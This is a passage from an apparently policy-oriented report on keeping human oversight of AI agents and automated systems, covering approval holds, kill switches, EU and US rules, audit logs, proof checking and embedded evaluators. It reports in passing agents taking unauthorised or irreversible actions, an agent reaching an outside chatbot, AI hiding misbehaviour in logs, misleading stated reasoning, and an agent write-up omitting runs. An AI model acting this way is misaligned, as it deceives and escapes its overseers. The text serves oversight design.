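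An agent that has asked for approval could also keep working as if the answer will be yes, but that puts pressure on the reviewer. A manager who sees three days of finished work that depends on their approval will find it harder to refuse. A safer design limits how much dependent work can build up before the agent must wait.

Selective holds use up reviewers' limited attention, so designers have to choose them carefully. Someone who reviews requests for five hours a day, spending ten minutes on each, can decide 30. If the agents take 3,000 actions a day, that person can properly review 1 per cent of them. Adding more holds would lead to hurried approvals again, like those in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

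It is better to choose which actions to hold for human review by their effects than by a list of forbidden commands, because harmless steps can combine to do harm. An agent might copy customer records to a shared folder and later make that folder public. Neither step looks dangerous alone, but together they let data leave the company. Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic task for a company supplying agents is to list every outside action an agent can take, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also want the limits on an agent's permissions enforced outside the language model, where an agent that misreads its instructions cannot override them.

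### Knowing when to use the switch

A kill switch helps with faults that automatic rules don't cover, but only if someone recognises the fault and feels free to act. Suppose disconnecting Knight's faulty router would have cost the firm $1 million in lost business, and finding the cause first would have taken ten minutes, with possible losses of $10 million a minute. Disconnecting it immediately would have been the better choice if there was more than a 1 per cent chance that the losses were real.

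People rarely do such calculations in an emergency, so a company should settle the rule beforehand. For example, the rule might require the person on duty to stop the system, without asking permission, if trades in a holding account exceed a set value and nobody can explain them within a minute. That person needs to know that they will not lose their job over a false alarm. Regular drills would test whether the switch still works after years of changes to the system, though each drill interrupts normal work.

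An off switch needs a route that does not pass through the system it controls. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that a platform released by the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2026 can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if the agent tries to leave its enclosure. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person, checking its authority before each act, and allowing that authority to be withdrawn at any time. Withdrawal would work only if other systems refused to deal with unregistered agents, so the proposal depends on wide adoption.

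### Rules that bind every rival

Each of these designs reduces speed or output somewhat. In the game between two firms described earlier, neither firm gains by restoring human review alone. A common rule can require both to restore it, much as shared trading halts apply to every stock exchange.

Liability can have a similar effect by making firms pay for their errors. Blycha and colleagues argue that published cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable. On their reading of the law, a company director could not responsibly deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. California filed a lawsuit on 16 November 2026 that may test part of this argument. It alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

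Rivals could also agree on limits without a regulator, but they would have to trust one another. Under the proposal for military circuit breakers, arms treaties would require every side to build the same mechanism into its weapons, even though defenders might suffer short-term defeats. AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups object that these commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

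### Europe's rule on human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

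This part of the Act was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes like recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles. Under Articles 2 and 3 of the regulation, AI in machinery will come under machinery law instead, with the same requirements carried over. CMS, another law firm, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards are ready.

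The article covers most of the right elements but sets no response time and no minimum share of cases that people must review. A stop button would hardly count as effective oversight of a system that does its damage in a tenth of a second, but the article leaves that judgment to standards bodies and courts. The draft standard on human oversight could supply these numbers. European standards bodies were aiming to finish the delayed drafts by the end of 2026.

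A bigger limitation is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will do little for most of the systems in the four fields, including the agents that do AI research. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent is mainly subject to rules on transparency and product security. The Act also excludes military systems, and its high-risk list leaves out trading.

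### American bills on the pace of AI

Three members of the US Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, have proposed regulating the pace of AI development directly. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to AI development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

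On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with a similar aim. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest. None of the four proposals is law.

| Proposal | Checks on models | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | CAISI could limit growth in capabilities or in inputs |
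| MONITOR Act | The government must approve a model before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |
| California's SB 27 | Independent evaluators verify companies' monthly reports | A cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement, and a wait before new models can help train others |

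SB 27's waiting period would stage the rollout of a new model for use in research, so evaluators could study the model before its mistakes affected the next model. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill but expects good objections to its main provisions. He writes that it could also lead to full speed limits on capability.

Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE draft. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt dangerous models would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. If that continued, Anthropic would make about 34 months of progress at the old pace in those 18 months.

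The AI company Anthropic has proposed something much narrower. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a draft the company circulated would allow a block only if a model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Such an emergency stop would do nothing about a gradual decline in how much of the agents' work people review, because no single step would pose an imminent threat on that scale.

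### Objections to a speed limit

Limiting the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure them, and the falling loss of OpenAI's models and the broader indices already give different estimates of how fast models are improving. A company could hold down its scores on the official test while its models improved at other tasks. Tests also measure a model only after it exists, so they might reveal a breach too late to prevent it.

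Computing power is easier to measure, but capping it does not hold the pace steady. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a company with a constant supply could do as much after a year as it could have done with 2.8 times the chips at the start. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. SB 27 is looser still because it caps the share of a company's computing power that may go to self-improvement. If the company's total doubles every seven months, the amount allowed doubles too.

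Requiring a certain level of human oversight would address the problem more directly than either cap. A regulator could, for example, ban a company from starting a large training run until people had reviewed a set fraction of the code changes behind it. But the regulator would have to check that the review was real, or companies would hire people to approve changes without reading them. To check, it would need planted faults, access to internal systems and staff who understood both. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily provide such expertise. They also note that national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement in Europe, which could delay action. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but penalties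 deter only companies that expect to get caught.

Rivals abroad are a harder problem, because an American law cannot slow a laboratory in China. How soon rivals catch up depends on the size of the lead and of the slowdown. If a country's companies are six months ahead and a rule halves their pace, foreign rivals who continue at the original pace catch up in a year. If the rule slows the companies by a tenth, catching up takes five years. The gap would close more slowly if the rivals made progress partly by copying the leaders. This favours modest limits, and oversight that slows work only a little, until governments can agree on more.

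The last objection is that slowing AI also delays its benefits. Arrow and Fisher's argument does not resolve this objection, because delay can have irreversible effects too. A patient who dies before a new drug arrives gains nothing from what people learned during the pause. A slowdown is justified only if people use the time, for instance to measure how many of the agents' faults get past their reviewers. If the evidence then shows that the risk is small, lawmakers should be able to relax the limit quickly. Under SB 27, California's emergency services office would review the computing cap and the waiting period every three months.

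## Designing records and results that people can check later

When nobody can judge an action in time, people may still be able to judge it afterwards. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes recorded the airliner's altitude as well as the missile launch, so US Navy investigators could tell that the crew had misread correct data. Investigators could not have ruled out a faulty radar from a record of the launch alone, and a faulty radar needs a different repair from a crew's misreading.

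### What a usable record contains

A record needs to include the inputs a system acted on as well as its actions. If a person took part, it also needs to include what their screen displayed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 relied on a missile symbol, so the radar data alone would not explain their decision.

Investigators usually have to combine records from several machines whose clocks disagree. Two events on different machines certainly happened in the recorded order only if their recorded times are far enough apart:

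*Smallest gap that proves the order = 2 × largest clock error*

If each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds, a program that appears to have sold shares 80 milliseconds after another may have sold first.

The record should also identify who or what authorised each step. European trading firms already have to know which program and which trader or client sent an order. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the permission was valid. If one agent passes work to another, the record has to show the chain of permission back through both agents to a person.

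Investigators must be able to tell whether anyone has altered the record. One common method uses a hash, a short code calculated from data. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. A forger could recalculate every later hash, but an outsider who had kept a copy of the latest hash from before the change would see that it no longer matched.

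Fingerprints do not prevent a system from writing a false entry. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, therefore recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record its behaviour as critical security equipment. He thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs. In one OpenAI case he cites, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Good records helped automatic monitoring flag this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

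An agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the stated reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

With a complete record, engineers can replay an event by running the system again with the same inputs, software version, settings and any random numbers it used. An AI agent is harder to replay because it also depends on websites and other programs that may have changed, so engineers have to store every reply it received.

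Replay also lets engineers test a fix. Knight Capital could have fed the same 212 orders to a copy of its router with a $2 million limit to see when the limit stopped the router. But a replay cannot show how other traders would have responded to the change, so even a perfect record of the 2010 flash crash would not show what would have happened without the five-second pause in futures trading.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

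US regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash, partly because they had to assemble records in different formats from many exchanges and firms. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers did not begin reporting until 2020.

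The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records each order for US-listed shares and options from when a broker receives it, through any changes and transfers between firms, until it is filled or canceled. Each customer has the same code at every broker, so investigators can follow one person's trading across firms. Firms have until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report, so investigators can use the records to explain a crash, but the records arrive far too late to help anyone stop it.

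The rules allow exchanges' clocks an error of 100 microseconds and brokers' clocks an error of 50 milliseconds. Records from two exchanges can therefore prove which event came first only if their timestamps differ by more than 200 microseconds. For two brokers, the difference must be more than 100 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to reconstruct a crash that lasts minutes, but not to show which of two brokers acted first in a race decided by microseconds, like those in London.

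The CAT also leaves out futures, which a different agency regulates. The flash crash began in E-mini futures, and Navinder Singh Sarao's fraudulent orders were for E-minis too. Investigators of a similar crash today would still have to combine CAT data with the futures exchange's records.

By the mid-2020s, the central system cost roughly $200 million a year or more to run, several times the early estimates. Firms pay separately to prepare their reports. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the central cost between the exchanges and the brokers on each side of a trade, but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out the formula in July 2025, finding that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

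The other dispute is about privacy. A database that links investors to all their orders would be valuable to hackers, and plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argued that the database amounts to searching people's financial records without suspicion of wrongdoing. The SEC stopped collecting social security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it also exempted firms from reporting individual investors' names, addresses and birth years. This later change gives up little of the record's value, because investigators can still follow a customer's code and ask the broker who it belongs to.

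### When a complete log is too long to read

The CAT takes in hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. At one record a second, a person would need about 9,500 years to read 300 billion. Programs therefore have to search the log, and people see only samples, summaries and whatever the programs flag.

A random sample with no faults in it can be falsely reassuring. Statisticians use a simple rule for this case, with 95 per cent confidence:

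*Highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked*

If a reviewer checks 300 of an agent's actions and finds nothing wrong, up to 1 per cent of its actions could still be faulty, or 10,000 in a million. To rule out a fault rate above one in 10,000, the reviewer would need to check about 30,000 actions and find no faults. A reviewer with less time can sample more heavily from the actions that could do the most harm, and should not let the agent know which actions will be checked.

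Summaries can leave out the event that matters. A table with one price per second could have missed the Goldman Sachs mini flash crash of October 2008.

Checking each claim in a summary against the log will expose false claims but not omissions. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the log, pick out some important events and see whether the summary mentions them. In Epoch AI's test of research agents, a reviewer who began with the list of training runs would have found the repeated runs that GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out.

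### Answers that are cheap to check

Reviewers don't need the log when the result itself is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 13,717,421 takes about 500 divisions if you try each prime number in turn. Checking the answer, 3,607 × 3,803, takes one multiplication, no matter who found it or how.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property on a far larger scale. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language called Lean. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier for computer code, one person would need about 20 years of 40-hour weeks to read it.

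A Lean proof can be checked without anyone reading it, because it breaks an argument into steps so small that a program, the kernel, can check each one against fixed rules. The kernel is much smaller than the proofs it checks, and other people can write their own versions of it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, on computers running dozens of processes at once. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support one feature of the proof, not because they found an error.

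Sutherland ran these checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, but he published the files and their fingerprints so that others could repeat the work without relying on that agent. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof the day after its release, reports that dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file. That file could not run code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere with the checkers. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

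People still had to check that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number between 10 and 11 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such numbers.

The hypothesis is that wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of its input is one half. Its formal statement is only two lines long and also excludes the input 1, where the function has no true value but Lean requires one. The statement depends on the definition of the zeta function, so experts had to check that too. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. Two separate tools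 confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement.

### Why most work has no certificate

Engineers can prove properties of ordinary software too, but they first have to write down exactly what it should do. Amazon has done this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers only the model, so engineers still rely on testing to check that the real code matches it.

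Knight Capital's engineers could in principle have proved that the router's new code would never send out more shares than the customer ordered. But the proof would not have covered the eighth server, which was still running the old code. Knight would also have had to confirm, perhaps by checking fingerprints of the installed code, that every server was running the new version.

AI agents are harder to certify because they work out what to do as they go. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts them with conventional trading systems, which follow strategies that people set beforehand. Nobody gives an agent a complete model of its task, so engineers have no full description of correct behaviour to check it against. They can still prove narrower claims, for example that an agent's software cannot open a certain database.

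A program can check an experiment's statistics but not whether the researchers measured the right thing. Similarly, a proof might show that a weapon never fires outside a given area, but it could not show that the aircraft on the radar is hostile, because that depends on the outside world and the sensors may be wrong.

### Keeping people able to check

Most later review still needs people who understand the work. Organisations can counter the loss of skill that comes with automation by having staff do some of the work by hand. Half a day every two weeks would take up 5 per cent of a full-time engineer's hours. Staff could also use stored records for realistic drills, replaying an old incident and trying to find the fault without knowing the answer, while managers track how long it takes.

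Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue. Rotation might have helped in Anthropic's experiment, where testers missed more of the dangerous commands late in a session, but the experiment did not test it. Rotating people too often leaves less time for oversight. If each newcomer needs 20 minutes to learn what is going on, that takes up a third of a one-hour shift but 8 per cent of a four-hour shift.

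Today's experts will eventually leave, so retaining them is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents while learning a job may never develop the skills to take over when an agent fails. They also cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own specialty, as when an experienced programmer works in a new language. A company that wants competent reviewers in ten years may have to give juniors some work that agents could do faster.

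### Outsiders with access

A company's own reviewers depend on it for their jobs, while outsiders usually see only what it chooses to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was trying to solve both problems by giving METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

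OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the four, Apollo Research set out its terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
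|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Company's control over the report | Can require redactions but cannot veto the report | Can request redactions, and must formally confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Can request redactions, and bars results about models used only inside OpenAI |
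| What the assessors can disclose | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions and refusals limit their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because the company's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

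The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for automated AI research, because a company may use its strongest models for research long before releasing them. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, so people outside the research teams will see them, but the public will not.

METR's current arrangement with Anthropic is stronger than its earlier one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no such veto over the embedded team.

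But assessors with wider access also learn more secrets that they cannot publish. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of the company's research speed, explaining that it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So readers mostly had to take METR's conclusions on trust.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR deserves little trust because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors' powers come from law. METR addresses part of the criticism by relying on donations and disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, though it accepts free use of companies' models.

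METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, as Gyges points out, but its access has given the public information that Anthropic had left out. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public report in August, but added in the private version that METR read that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

### Mistakes that review finds too late

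The value of later review depends on how often a mistake recurs. If a fault does harm once a month and reviewers find it after two weeks, they will probably prevent the second case. If it does harm 1,000 times a day, 14,000 cases will have happened by then. Review can also help repair some of the harm, as when exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash.

Some actions cannot be undone. A company that finds a fault in its training code can retrain the model, but if an agent has published customers' medical records, the company can only stop it from publishing more. Human review can prevent the first such mistake only if it takes place before the agent acts.
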